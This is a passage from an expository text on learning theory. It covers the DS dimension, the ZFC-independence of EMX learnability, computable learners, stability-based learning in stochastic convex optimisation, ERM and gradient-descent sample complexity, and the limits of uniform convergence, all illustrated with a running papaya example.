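For d = 4 this is a success rate of only 20%, but a learner can combine such predictors into a short list of candidate labels. In a sample of 1,000 papayas, there must be four whose labels give a predictor that is right on at least a fifth of the sample. The learner sets aside the papayas this predictor gets right and repeats the process with the rest. After at most 35 rounds none are left, so for every papaya in the sample at least one of the predictors is right. Together the predictors use at most 140 examples, a number that grows only like the logarithm of the sample size. Because the predictors depend on so little of a large sample, and at least one is right on every papaya in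 it, at least one will probably be right on most new papayas too.

The learner then chooses among at most 35 labels for each papaya. This reduces the problem to the case of finitely many labels, which was already known to be learnable.

To show that the Natarajan dimension is not enough, Brukhim and colleagues used topology to construct a class with Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension. One example for three objects is a surface made of 54 triangles, with 27 corners in three colours. Each colour stands for an object, each corner for a label and each triangle for a labelling of the three objects. For each corner of a triangle, a neighbouring triangle differs only in that corner, so the labellings form a pseudo-cube. For more objects, they used a construction of higher-dimensional spaces by Tadeusz Januszkiewicz and Jacek Świątkowski.

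### How many examples are needed

The learner of 2022 needed about d^1.5/ε examples in the realisable case, up to logarithmic factors, while the lower bound was of order d/ε. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, closed this gap by proving that

m ≥ 9.64·(d + log(2/δ))/ε

examples are enough. The proof settles a conjecture that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz made in 2014. The conjecture concerns the prediction task behind the OIG dimension, in which the learner knows the true labels of all but one of n objects. Pabbaraju showed, building on an algebraic description of the DS dimension by Hanneke and others, that some strategy errs for at most d of the n choices of the hidden object, whatever the true rule. When the hidden object is random, the probability of an error is therefore at most d/n. A majority vote among such predictors, trained on longer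 and longer initial parts of the sample, turns this average into a guarantee with high probability. Pabbaraju also deduced that, for countably many labels and a fixed distribution, a class again has one of the three optimal speeds found for two labels.

In the agnostic case the Natarajan dimension matters after all. Cohen and colleagues showed that two dimensions together determine the sample size, and with Pabbaraju's improvement it is, up to logarithmic factors,

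DS/ε + (Nat + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where DS and Nat are the two dimensions. Suppose the DS dimension is 100 and the Natarajan dimension is 1. Ignoring constants, logarithms and δ, the two terms are 1,000 and 100 at ε = 0.1, but 100,000 and 1,000,000 at ε = 0.001. For high accuracy, then, the Natarajan dimension determines most of the cost. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) describes the division of labour in its own proof: the DS dimension controls whether a correct label is represented at all, and the Natarajan dimension controls the difficulty of choosing among those that are.

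Noisy labels make it harder to build a good list. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the label is 0 for a third of all objects and otherwise one of K other labels at random. With K = 1,000, a list of these other labels contains the right one two-thirds of the time, while always answering 0 is right only a third of the time. Yet any prediction from the list is right less than 0.1% of the time. They therefore design their learner to meet the stricter condition that whenever the best rule in the class is right, its label is almost always on the list.

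### A problem that the axioms do not settle

The VC, fat-shattering and DS dimensions each apply to one kind of learning problem. In *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017; revised journal version 2019), Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues proved that no dimension of the usual kind can cover all learning problems, as researchers had long hoped one would. The result concerns a general problem called *EMX*, for "estimating the maximum", in which the learner sees an unlabeled sample from an unknown distribution P and must choose from a given family a set whose probability under P is nearly as high as possible.

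In the central example, the family consists of all finite subsets of [0,1]. Suppose softness can be any number in this interval, but only countably many values occur at the market. The newcomer must write a finite list of values that, with probability at least 2/3, covers at least 2/3 of future papayas. Listing only the values in the sample is not enough if P is spread evenly over a very large number of values.

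The task is easy if the values are whole numbers. After seeing three papayas, the newcomer lists every number from 0 up to the largest value seen. Let k be the smallest number for which at least two-thirds of papayas have a value of k or less. The list covers less than two-thirds of future papayas only if all three values were below k. Each value is below k with probability less than 2/3, so the probability that all three are is less than (2/3)³, or about 30%. The method relies on each whole number having only finitely many predecessors, and no ordering of the interval gives every point finitely many predecessors.

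Ben-David and colleagues showed that the task is equivalent to a form of compression. Alice receives a finite set S and sends Bob some of its members, and Bob must answer with a finite set that contains all of S. They agree on a method in advance, and Alice may send at most a fixed number of points, however large S is. If the points are whole numbers, she can send just the largest, and Bob can answer with every whole number up to it.

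A learner yields a compression method. Suppose the learner needs n draws, and let S contain more than 3n/2 points. If P is uniform on S, the learner must sometimes return a set that covers at least two-thirds of S. Since n is less than two-thirds of the number of points in S, this set contains some point x of S that was not drawn, and Alice can leave out x. Bob runs the learner on every selection of n points from those he receives and combines the results, which include x. Conversely, if Alice can always leave out one point from sets of some fixed size, repeating the method compresses larger sets, and a good compression method gives a learner.

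### The size of the continuum

The number of points Alice must send depends on how many there are to choose from. Mathematicians write ℵ₀ for the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ for the next larger infinite size, and so on.

One point is never enough for an uncountable set. Suppose it were, and take a countably infinite sequence of distinct points y₁, y₂, …. Bob's answers to these points and to an empty message are finite sets, so together they contain only countably many points, and some x is in none of them. When Alice receives x and yᵢ, she must therefore send x. Bob's answer to x would then have to contain every yᵢ, but it is finite.

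Two points are enough for a set of size ℵ₁. We can order such a set so that each point has only countably many predecessors. Alice sends the last point of S in this order. Bob can number its predecessors 0, 1, 2, …, by a scheme agreed in advance, and Alice also sends the point of S with the highest number. In general, a set of size ℵₖ requires k + 1 points.

The family of finite subsets of [0,1] is therefore learnable exactly when the interval has size ℵₖ for some whole number k. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that the interval has size ℵ₁. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that if the standard axioms of set theory, called ZFC, are consistent, they neither prove nor refute this hypothesis. The axioms also allow the interval to be larger than every ℵₖ, so they do not settle whether the newcomer's task is possible.

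### Why no general dimension exists

To prove that a class has VC dimension at least d, it is enough to exhibit d points and 2ᵈ rules from the class that shatter them. For the other dimensions too, finitely many points and members of the class are enough to show that the dimension is at least d. Ben-David and colleagues call this property *finite character*. Their formal definition allows any statement that refers only to points of the domain and members of the class.

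Such a statement can't depend on the size of the continuum. Two models of set theory can contain the same real numbers, and so the same finite sets of them, yet the continuum can have a different size in each, because a model can lack the functions that would match the reals with a smaller set. A dimension of finite character has the same value in both models, but the family is learnable in only one of them. So no such dimension can be finite exactly when a family is learnable.

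The result does not affect the fundamental theorem for two labels, and some quantities can still characterize EMX learnability. For the finite sets, the number of points Alice must send is finite exactly when the family is learnable. But that number cannot be determined from any finite collection of points and sets.

### Learners as arbitrary functions

The mathematician K. P. Hart objected in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2019) that the problem is not really undecidable. Hart points out that the learners in the positive case are arbitrary functions that rely on the axiom of choice and resemble no recognisable algorithm. If we require the learner to be *Borel measurable*, as practically every function that anyone can write down is, then no learner exists, whatever the size of the continuum, and Hart therefore concludes that "EMX-learning is impossible".

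The argument is easiest for continuous functions. Suppose Alice drops one of m + 1 points, and her choice varies continuously with the points. Then she must always drop the point of the same rank, say the second smallest. But that point can move anywhere between its neighbours without changing her message, and Bob's finite answer can't contain every value it could take. Hart extends this to Borel functions, which are continuous on a large enough part of the domain. Hart also notes that the original motivation doesn't require the interval. A compression method exists for the rational numbers because they are countable.

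This reply removes the dependence on set theory for the finite sets, so this particular proof that no dimension exists no longer applies. But it does not supply a general dimension, and other results suggest that none exists. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) proves that, for learners that see only the rewards of the options they try, no dimension of finite character determines which classes are learnable, even among classes whose learnability is provable in ZFC. *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for learners that must estimate the distribution.

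The finite sets are not the only such case. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) gives a class of VC dimension 2 for which ZFC does not settle whether a deterministic learner can succeed if it sees only positive examples and must return a member of the class. ZFC does prove that a randomised learner can succeed under the same conditions. The paper also cites an independence result for proper learning with many labels.

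### Computable learners

In response to the undecidability result, *On Learnability with Computable Learners* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) proposed a stricter requirement, that the learner be a computer program. Objects are now whole numbers, and there are two labels again. The program must always stop and return a computable rule, but its running time doesn't matter.

Finite VC dimension is then no longer enough. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) recounts an example from Agarwal and colleagues. In it, all computer programs are numbered, and rule hᵢ labels 2i as 1, labels 2i + 1 as 1 if program i eventually stops when given the input i, and labels everything else 0. The class has VC dimension 1, and each rule is computable because it labels at most two objects as 1. But if every training example is the object 2i with label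 1, a proper learner has to return hᵢ, since no other rule labels 2i as 1. Checking how hᵢ labels 2i + 1 would then reveal whether program i stops on input i, and Turing proved that no program can determine this for every i.

A program can still learn this class if it may return rules outside it. It can run ERM on the larger class of all rules with at most two positive objects, which contains no information about programs. But Sterkenburg constructed a class of finite VC dimension that no program can learn even when it may return rules outside the class, although a program can decide which rules belong to the class.

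Sterkenburg found a close counterpart of the fundamental theorem for proper learners. If the sample size must also be computable, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite and some program carries out ERM. To get ERM from a learner, a program treats the n given examples as the whole distribution and requires an error less than 1/n above the best. It runs the learner on every sample of the required size drawn from these examples and keeps the output that makes the fewest errors on them. Error rates on n examples are multiples of 1/n, so this output has the lowest possible empirical risk.

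*Find a witness or shatter* (2023) shows that learners that may return any computable rule can learn a class exactly when its *effective* VC dimension is finite. This dimension is at most k if some program, given any k + 1 objects, outputs a labelling of them that no rule in the class produces. In the example with halting programs, "1, 1, 1" is such a labelling for any three objects.

Some undecidability remains even when learners must be computable. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide a non-trivial question about what other programs compute. Sterkenburg uses it to show that no program can decide, for every computably described class, whether that class is learnable. Matthias Caro had reached a similar conclusion for ordinary PAC learning in *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021).

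For a simple example, let a program search for a contradiction in ZFC and stop if it finds one. For each s such that the program is still running after s steps, let the class contain every rule whose positive objects all lie between 1 and s. If the program stops, the class is finite and learnable. If it runs forever, the class has infinite VC dimension and is not learnable. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem ZFC can't prove this. The class is still learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, but the axioms do not settle whether that dimension is finite.

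## Convex losses in many dimensions: learning by stability

The newcomer who had to list softness values had no labels to predict. Vapnik's *general learning setting* covers such tasks as well as classification and regression. It needs only a set of possible examples z, a hypothesis class H, and any bounded loss function f(h, z). In the listing task, the loss is 1 for a papaya whose softness is missing from the list. If the newcomer wants to place k market stalls, a hypothesis is a set of k locations, and the loss is the squared distance from a customer's home to the nearest stall.

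True risk R(h) is still the expected loss on a new example, and empirical risk Rₘ(h) is still the average loss on the sample. A problem is learnable if some learner's expected true risk approaches the lowest true risk in H at a rate that holds for every distribution. Uniform convergence still guarantees that ERM succeeds, because the 2ε argument does not depend on labels. It is less clear whether ERM can succeed without uniform convergence.

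### The key theorem

Vapnik saw that ERM can succeed for a trivial reason even when uniform convergence fails. Suppose we add to any class, however rich, one hypothesis whose loss on every example is lower than that of all the others. ERM then always picks the new hypothesis, even if the empirical risks of the others are far from their true risks. This construction is impossible for a two-label class of infinite VC dimension, because some rule in the class already makes no errors on a shattered sample, and an added rule can't do better.

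To exclude such cases, Vapnik asked more of ERM. Choose a number c and discard every hypothesis with true risk below c. ERM is *strictly consistent* under a distribution if, for every c, the lowest empirical risk among the remaining hypotheses converges in probability to the lowest true risk among them. A suitable c removes the dominant hypothesis, and the others then have to pass the test on their own. Vapnik's *key theorem* states that ERM is strictly consistent exactly when

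sup over h in H of (R(h) − Rₘ(h)) → 0 in probability.

This is *one-sided* uniform convergence. It allows hypotheses to have a higher average loss on the sample than their expected loss, since only those with a lower loss on the sample can cause ERM to choose badly.

*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) showed that, in the general setting, ERM can learn some nontrivial problems without uniform convergence, and that it cannot learn some other learnable problems at all. The theorem had seemed to imply that learning by ERM requires uniform convergence in this setting too, except in trivial cases.

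### Hidden coordinates

Their example asks for the centre of a distribution when parts of each observation are missing. Suppose a laboratory measures 1,024 chemical properties of each papaya, scaled so that the resulting vector x has length at most 1. Each report omits some of the measurements. The newcomer must choose a typical profile h, also of length at most 1, and the loss is the distance between h and x over the reported coordinates:

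f(h, z) = √( sum of (hᵢ − xᵢ)² over the reported coordinates i ).

This loss is convex in h, like the losses in Schurz's guarantee for meta-induction. It is also *1-Lipschitz*, which means that moving h by a distance t changes the loss by at most t.

Suppose every papaya has the profile 0, and each report omits each measurement independently with probability 1/2. The best hypothesis is h = 0, which has zero loss. After ten reports, the probability that a given coordinate has never appeared is 1/1,024, so the probability that at least one of the 1,024 coordinates is missing from all ten is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰²⁴, or about 0.63. Let j be such a coordinate, and let eⱼ be the profile with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. This profile has zero loss on the sample, so ERM may return it. But half of all future reports will include coordinate j, so the true risk of eⱼ is 1/2.

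With infinitely many coordinates, some coordinate is almost surely missing from every report in the sample, so uniform convergence fails at every sample size. For a sample of m reports, 2ᵐ coordinates are enough to make it fail. A limit on length gives uniform convergence for linear functions in any number of dimensions, as we saw from their Rademacher complexity, but it does not guarantee uniform convergence for convex losses in general.

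One might blame the choice among minimisers, because h = 0 fits the sample just as well. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore add a small term to the loss,

0.01·Σ 2⁻ⁱ(hᵢ − 1)²,

which pulls every coordinate slightly towards 1 and makes the minimiser unique. That minimiser must have length exactly 1. If it were shorter, we could move a coordinate that no report included a little closer to 1, which would reduce the added term and leave the distances unchanged. But every profile of length 1 has a true risk of at least 1/2. The squared length of its reported part is 1/2 on average, and since this quantity is never above 1, its square root is at least as large. The profile 0 has a true risk of at most 0.01. So ERM fails here at every sample size, whichever way it breaks ties.

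### Adding a penalty

A small change to ERM solves this problem and every other problem of *stochastic convex optimisation*. In these problems, H is a closed convex set of vectors of length at most B, and the loss is convex and L-Lipschitz in h. Instead of the empirical risk alone, the learner minimises

J(h) = Rₘ(h) + (λ/2)‖h‖²,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and λ > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. In the example, the penalty easily outweighs the added term. With ten reports, the first coordinate that none of them includes is on average about the thousandth, where the pull towards 1 is of order 10⁻³⁰³.

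The general proof compares two minimisers. Let h₁ minimise J on the original sample, and let h₂ minimise it after someone has replaced one of the m examples. The penalty makes J curve upwards around its minimum, so

J(h₂) − J(h₁) ≥ (λ/2)‖h₂ − h₁‖².

On the altered sample h₂ does at least as well as h₁. The two samples differ only in the old example and the new one, each with weight 1/m, and on each of these the losses of h₁ and h₂ differ by at most L‖h₂ − h₁‖. Therefore

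J(h₂) − J(h₁) ≤ (2L/m)‖h₂ − h₁‖.

The two inequalities together give ‖h₂ − h₁‖ ≤ 4L/(λm), so replacing one example changes the loss on any example, seen or unseen, by at most 4L²/(λm).

This limits the gap between true and empirical risk. The true risk is the expected loss on a fresh example. If we swap that example into the sample and train again, its loss becomes a training loss. The expected gap is therefore the expected change in an example's loss when the example enters the sample, which is at most 4L²/(λm). Write ĥ for the learner's hypothesis and g for the best one in H. Since ĥ minimises J,

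E[R(ĥ)] ≤ E[J(ĥ)] + 4L²/(λm) ≤ E[J(g)] + 4L²/(λm) ≤ R(g) + λB²/2 + 4L²/(λm).

A large λ makes the learner stable but biases it towards zero, and a small λ does the reverse. The best compromise, λ = √8·L/(B√m), gives

E[R(ĥ)] ≤ R(g) + LB·√(8/m).

With L = B = 1 and 10,000 examples, the expected excess risk is at most 0.028, even in infinitely many dimensions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also give a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. Its main term is 4LB/√(δm), or about 0.18 at δ = 0.05.

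### Why a cap on length is not enough

Statisticians have used this penalty for more than half a century. Learning theorists usually treat it as a substitute for a limit on length, which is meant to shrink the class enough for uniform convergence to hold. In the problem of hidden coordinates, no positive limit r is small enough, because the profile r·eⱼ satisfies the limit and has an empirical risk of 0 but a true risk of r/2.

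No fixed r works for every distribution either. If all papayas have the profile 0, ERM with the cap may return r·eⱼ, whose true risk is r/2. If they all have the profile e₁, every permitted hypothesis has a true risk of at least (1 − r)/2, although e₁ has zero risk. For any r, either r/2 or (1 − r)/2 is at least 1/4.

The penalty works in both cases because its effect depends on the data. If all papayas have the profile 0, the penalised minimiser is 0. If they all have the profile e₁, the reports pull the first coordinate towards 1 with a force equal to the fraction of reports that include it, and the penalty pulls it back with a force of at most λ. When λ is smaller than that fraction, the minimiser is exactly e₁. The penalty is decisive only for coordinates about which the sample contains little or no information.

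If we count the penalty as part of the loss, the penalised learner is ERM for a new loss, so ERM succeeds on this loss even though uniform convergence still fails. When all papayas have the profile 0, the hypothesis t·eⱼ has empirical risk λt²/2 and true risk t/2 + λt²/2. The gap of t/2 persists at every sample size, and it makes up most of the true risk even for hypotheses close to the best one.

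The key theorem still holds, because ERM is not *strictly* consistent here. Take λ = 1/2, c = 0.1 and t = 0.2. The true risk of t·eⱼ is then 0.11, so it remains when we discard every hypothesis with true risk below c, but its empirical risk is only 0.01. Strict consistency was meant to exclude trivial problems, in which one hypothesis dominates the others. It also excludes this problem, even though no hypothesis dominates here, since papayas could have any profile.

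### Stability in place of uniform convergence

Rogers and Wagner had already used stability in 1978 to analyse the nearest-neighbour rule, which can produce too many different labellings for uniform convergence to help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a problem in the general setting is learnable exactly when it has a stable learner whose empirical risk approaches the lowest possible, at a rate that holds for all distributions. They call a learner stable if replacing one of its m training examples changes its loss on any other example by an amount that, averaged over the m possible positions of the replacement, shrinks to zero as m grows.

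Such a learner succeeds for much the same reason as the penalised one. Stability keeps its true risk close to its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is close to the lowest in the class, so it is not much above the empirical risk of the best hypothesis.

To prove the converse, we take an arbitrary successful learner A and run it on only √m of the m examples. This new learner is stable, because most replacements affect examples it doesn't use. Its empirical risk is close to its true risk, because it doesn't use most of the sample. We still have to prove that this empirical risk is nearly the lowest possible. To do so, we give A a small random subsample of the sample. We can regard the subsample as a draw from D, so A's true risk is close to the lowest in the class. We can also regard it as a draw from the uniform distribution over the sample, so A's empirical risk is close to the lowest. These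 two risks are nearly equal, again because A doesn't use most of the sample. Hence the lowest empirical risk is close to the lowest true risk.

In a learnable problem, then, the lowest empirical risk is informative about the lowest true risk even when the hypothesis that ERM returns is useless. With hidden coordinates, both risks are 0.

This also gives a way to prove that a problem is not learnable. In the earlier example of finite lists of softness values, if softness is spread continuously over [0,1], every finite list has a true risk of 1, but the list of sampled values has an empirical risk of 0. If the problem were learnable, these two risks would agree, so it is not learnable. The proof assumes that the learner is measurable, so it supports Hart's conclusion about finite sets but does not exclude the non-measurable learners that the axioms of set theory may allow.

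*Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, an earlier conference paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, measures stability by removing an example instead of replacing it. It finds that an exact ERM learner is stable in this sense under all distributions if and only if it succeeds under all of them. But the details of the definition matter. The paper reports a simple counterexample to an earlier claim by Bousquet and Elisseeff that a certain weak form of stability keeps empirical and true risk close for any learner.

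### What the characterisation costs

Stability is a property of a learner, unlike the VC dimension, which is a property of a class and can often be calculated by hand. To prove a problem learnable through stability, one has to find a stable learner that nearly minimises empirical risk, and the theorem gives no method for finding one. Ebtekar and colleagues add that the usual definition of stability favours no particular form of hypothesis, so it gives no reason to prefer simple ones.

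One learning rule succeeds on every learnable problem, though nobody could carry it out. It searches all possible methods, including randomised ones, for turning m examples into a hypothesis, and uses the one that minimises the sum of two quantities. The first is the largest amount by which the method's empirical risk can exceed the minimum, and the second is the largest change in loss that replacing one example can cause. ERM would minimise the first, and a learner that ignores the data would minimise the second.

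Converting a learner A into a stable one also wastes data. Given 10,000 examples, the stable learner uses only 100, and the bound on its excess empirical risk depends on how well A does with ten. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hoped for a more combinatorial condition, closer to the VC dimension. The later result on estimating the maximum leaves less room for such a condition, because the listing task belongs to the general setting and no dimension of finite character covers every task in that setting.

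A learner can also succeed without being stable. Suppose the newcomer must name a finite set of softness values that future papayas will avoid. The empty set is always correct. Consider a learner that returns the empty set if two sampled papayas have the same softness, and otherwise returns the sampled values. If softness is continuous, it returns the sampled values, which have the worst possible empirical risk but a true risk of zero. If softness is discrete, either a value repeats and the learner returns the empty set, or the sampled values are probably rare. The learner therefore succeeds under every distribution, though it is unstable and does not come close to minimising empirical risk.

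High confidence can also be harder to obtain. In one of their examples, every ERM learner is stable and succeeds on average, but its excess risk is 1 with probability of order 1/√m. Reducing that probability to δ takes a sample of order 1/δ², whereas with two labels the required sample grows only logarithmically in 1/δ. A learner can avoid this problem by dividing the sample, training separately on each part except the last, and using the last part to choose among the results. About ln(2/δ) training runs are enough, or six for δ = 0.01.

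### How many examples ERM needs

In d dimensions, covering numbers give uniform convergence for convex Lipschitz losses, so ERM succeeds with enough examples. The hidden-coordinate example shows only that ERM may need more than log₂ d examples, which is few even when d is large. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that it may need a number proportional to d.

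The hidden coordinates use one dimension for each direction in which ERM can go wrong. Feldman fits many more directions into the same space by not requiring them to be orthogonal. In d dimensions there are at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most 1/2. Each example is a random subset V that contains each vector with probability 1/2, and the loss of h is the largest of 1/2 and the products w·h for w in V. After d/6 examples, some vector w has appeared in none of the subsets with probability at least 0.63, by the same calculation as before. The loss of w on every sampled subset is 1/2, the lowest possible. On a new subset, its loss is 1 with probability 1/2 and 1/2 otherwise, so its true risk is 3/4. For 100 examples, this construction needs 600 dimensions, while the hidden coordinates need 2¹⁰⁰.

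Feldman also proved that uniform convergence needs a sample of order d/ε², but proved a lower bound of only d/ε + 1/ε² for ERM. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) showed in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization* that this smaller number is enough for ERM, up to logarithmic factors. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and takes L = B = 1.

| What must succeed | Order of sample size | d = 1,000,000, ε = 0.01 |
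|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 10 billion |
| Every ERM learner | d/ε + 1/ε² | 100 million |
| Some learner | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

Their proof shows why ERM does better than uniform convergence. It takes about 1/ε² tosses to tell a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε from one with probability 1/2 − ε, but only about 1/ε to tell probability ε from 2ε. Convexity produces the second kind of comparison. Let g be the best hypothesis, and suppose for simplicity that it lies in the interior of H. On each example, the loss lies on or above its tangent at g, so the loss minus the tangent is never negative. The slopes of these tangents average to zero under D, because g is a minimum, so the expected difference at h equals the excess risk R(h) − R(g). If the excess risk is 2ε, the average difference on the sample falls below ε only with probability of order exp(−cεm) for some constant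 c. A union bound over a grid of about (1/ε)ᵈ hypotheses then gives the term d/ε. The tangents are linear, so their sample average is accurate to order 1/√m in any dimension, which gives the term 1/ε².

These gaps depend on convexity. *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) proves that for Lipschitz losses that need not be convex, uniform convergence, ERM and the best possible learner all need order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples. The gaps also depend on the shape of H. If H is a cube and we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, even linear losses need this many examples. Restricting hypotheses to whole-number coordinates can reduce the number needed. In a ball of radius 1, only 0 and its 2d nearest neighbours remain, so the finite-class bound applies and ln d replaces d.

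The Lipschitz condition matters for ERM too. Feldman shows that if losses are convex and bounded but can be arbitrarily steep, ERM can fail at every sample size, even in two dimensions, on problems that another learner solves with about 1/ε² examples.

### A unique minimiser that overfits

In Feldman's construction, h = 0 also minimises the empirical risk, and it has the lowest true risk. Feldman therefore asked whether the minimiser could be both unique and bad without exponentially many dimensions. Burla and Livni (2026) proved that it can in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. They constructed a problem in 6m dimensions where, with probability at least 1/2, the minimiser is unique and its excess risk is above a constant independent of m.

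Burla and Livni achieve this by dividing h into two parts. A linear term in the loss makes the first part record which examples are in the sample. Another convex term depends on this record and moves the second part towards the vector that is bad for that sample. Adding random noise to Feldman's loss would not work, because the average noise would have to point towards the vector that is bad for the sample, but linear losses converge uniformly, so the average noise is nearly the same for every sample.

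Their result also covers hypotheses that only nearly minimise the empirical risk. In the earlier example with a unique minimiser, some hypotheses with an exponentially small excess empirical risk still did well. In the new example, every hypothesis whose empirical risk is within order m^(−3/2) of the minimum does badly. The penalised learner comes within order m^(−1/2) of the minimum and always succeeds. With 10,000 examples, these distances are 0.000001 and 0.01, ignoring constants. It is not known what can happen between them.

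### Gradient descent

Learners often minimise empirical risk by *gradient descent*. They start from h = 0, take T steps of size η in the direction that reduces the empirical risk fastest, return to the nearest point of H after any step that leaves it, and output the average of the points visited. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024) showed that this gradual search does not always avoid bad minimisers and can need a sample of order √d. Livni (2024) raised this lower bound to order d in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. With the usual step size 1/√T and up to about m^1.5 steps, the excess risk can be of order d/m + 1/√m, no better than that of the worst ERM learner.

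Smaller steps make gradient descent stable. Livni quotes a bound by Bassily and colleagues, under which the expected excess risk is at most of order

1/(ηT) + η√T + ηT/m.

The first term is the error from stopping early, and the other two measure instability. With T = m² and η = m^(−3/2), all three are 1/√m, whatever the dimension. But this choice of T requires a lot of computing time, since 10,000 examples take 100 million steps, each of which uses the whole sample.

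Training for too long undoes the benefit. Burla and Livni prove that the excess risk can be of order √(ηT/m^1.5). For 10,000 examples, the upper bound becomes vacuous when ηT is around 10,000, and gradient descent fails badly on their construction once ηT reaches about a million. Earlier constructions of this kind needed exponentially many steps. For *smooth* losses, whose gradient changes gradually, the term η√T disappears from the stability bound, and these lower bounds do not apply.

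*Stochastic gradient descent* uses one example per step. A single pass through m examples with steps of size 1/√m achieves an excess risk of order 1/√m in any dimension, which is the best possible rate. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) shows that a second pass with the same step size can raise the excess risk to a constant. During the first pass, each example is new when the learner reaches it, so each step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true risk. By the second pass, h may already encode the sample, and later steps can lead towards a hypothesis that is bad for that sample.

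Stability doesn't explain why the first pass succeeds, because the stability bound is already vacuous at this step size. Vansover-Hager and colleagues also prove that the empirical risk after one pass can exceed the true risk by a constant. So the best-known optimal learner for these problems, like the perverse learner above, can be neither stable nor close to minimising empirical risk.

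## Linear classifiers that fit noise: good predictions without uniform convergence

Nearly every guarantee so far had to hold for all distributions, or for a stated family of them. Someone who has trained a classifier and found that it works may instead want to know why this algorithm did well on this distribution. Half-spaces in a million dimensions have VC dimension 1,000,001, so no learner given 1,000 examples can succeed on every distribution, though one may still do very well on some of them.

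Many researchers tried to explain such successes with uniform convergence. The class of large neural networks is too rich for a useful bound, but the training algorithm may only return networks from a small part of the class, and a bound on that part would be enough. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed problems in which this strategy fails no matter how small that part is.

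### A million irrelevant measurements

Suppose a laboratory takes one informative and D irrelevant measurements of each papaya. The label y is +1 for tasty and −1 for not tasty, with equal probability. If the sample has m papayas, the informative measurement is 2/√m for a tasty papaya and −2/√m otherwise. Each irrelevant measurement is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 32/D, whatever the label, so the squares of one papaya's irrelevant measurements add up to about 32.

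The learner multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and predicts the sign of the score. The weights start at zero. The learner makes one pass through the sample, and the gradient step for each papaya adds its measurements, multiplied by its label, to the weights. At the end, the informative measurement has weight 2√m. Each irrelevant measurement has a weight equal to the sum of its values across the sampled papayas, each value multiplied by that papaya's label.

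With m = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the informative measurement contributes 2√m · 2/√m = 4 to the score, where a positive contribution favours the true label. A sampled papaya's own irrelevant measurements are part of the weights, so they contribute the sum of their squares, which is 32. The irrelevant measurements of the other sampled papayas add a random amount with standard deviation √(32 · 32 · m/D), or about 1.

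| Papaya | Informative part | Own noise | Others' noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 4 | 32 | ± 1 | about 36 |
| New | 4 | none | ± 1 | about 4 |
| In the sample, with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | ± 1 | about −28 |

The learner makes no errors on the sample. It mislabels a new papaya only if the random part falls below −4, which happens about 4 times in 100,000. But if we change the sign of every irrelevant measurement in the sample, the learner mislabels all 1,000 papayas.

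If D stays fixed in this construction, more data makes predictions worse, because the informative measurement shrinks as m grows. With 10,000 papayas and the same D, the error would be about 11%. Nagarajan and Kolter regard this effect as an artefact and describe a variant without it, in which the learner also has to estimate the boundary from the informative measurements.

### The tightest possible bound

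A uniform bound may fail on a fraction δ of samples. So choose a set G of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ, and let H_G contain only the classifiers that the learner returns on samples in G. Writing R_S(h) for the empirical risk of h on the sample S, Nagarajan and Kolter define the *tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound* as the smallest number β for which some choice of G gives

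|R(h) − R_S(h)| ≤ β for every h in H_G and every S in G.

Removing more classifiers would not help, because the bound would no longer cover those the learner typically returns. Any two-sided uniform bound that covers them is therefore at least β.

Their theorem states that, for δ below 1/4 and D large enough compared with m, the learner's true risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, yet β is at least 1 − ε. To prove it, write S′ for the sample S with its noise reversed. The normal distribution is symmetric, so S′ has the same distribution as S. Draw S at random and consider four ways in which it could be unsuitable:

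- S lies outside G;
- S′ lies outside G;
- the classifier h trained on S has true risk above ε;
- h labels some papaya in S′ correctly.

Each of the four events has probability at most δ. Their probabilities add up to less than 1, so some sample S avoids all four. Its classifier h belongs to H_G and S′ belongs to G, but R(h) ≤ ε and R_{S′}(h) = 1. The gap is at least 1 − ε, or 0.99996 in the example.

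Although the bad sample S′ is extremely improbable, discarding it doesn't solve the problem, because each classifier has a different bad sample and G has to be the same for all of them. The definition compares h with S′ even though the learner produced h from S and would have returned another classifier from S′. With δ = 0.05, at least 80% of samples avoid all four problems, so a bound whose value depends on the classifier is also nearly vacuous for most classifiers.

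The constants in the written proof require D to be about 11.6 million when m = 1,000, but the scores above show that a million is plenty.

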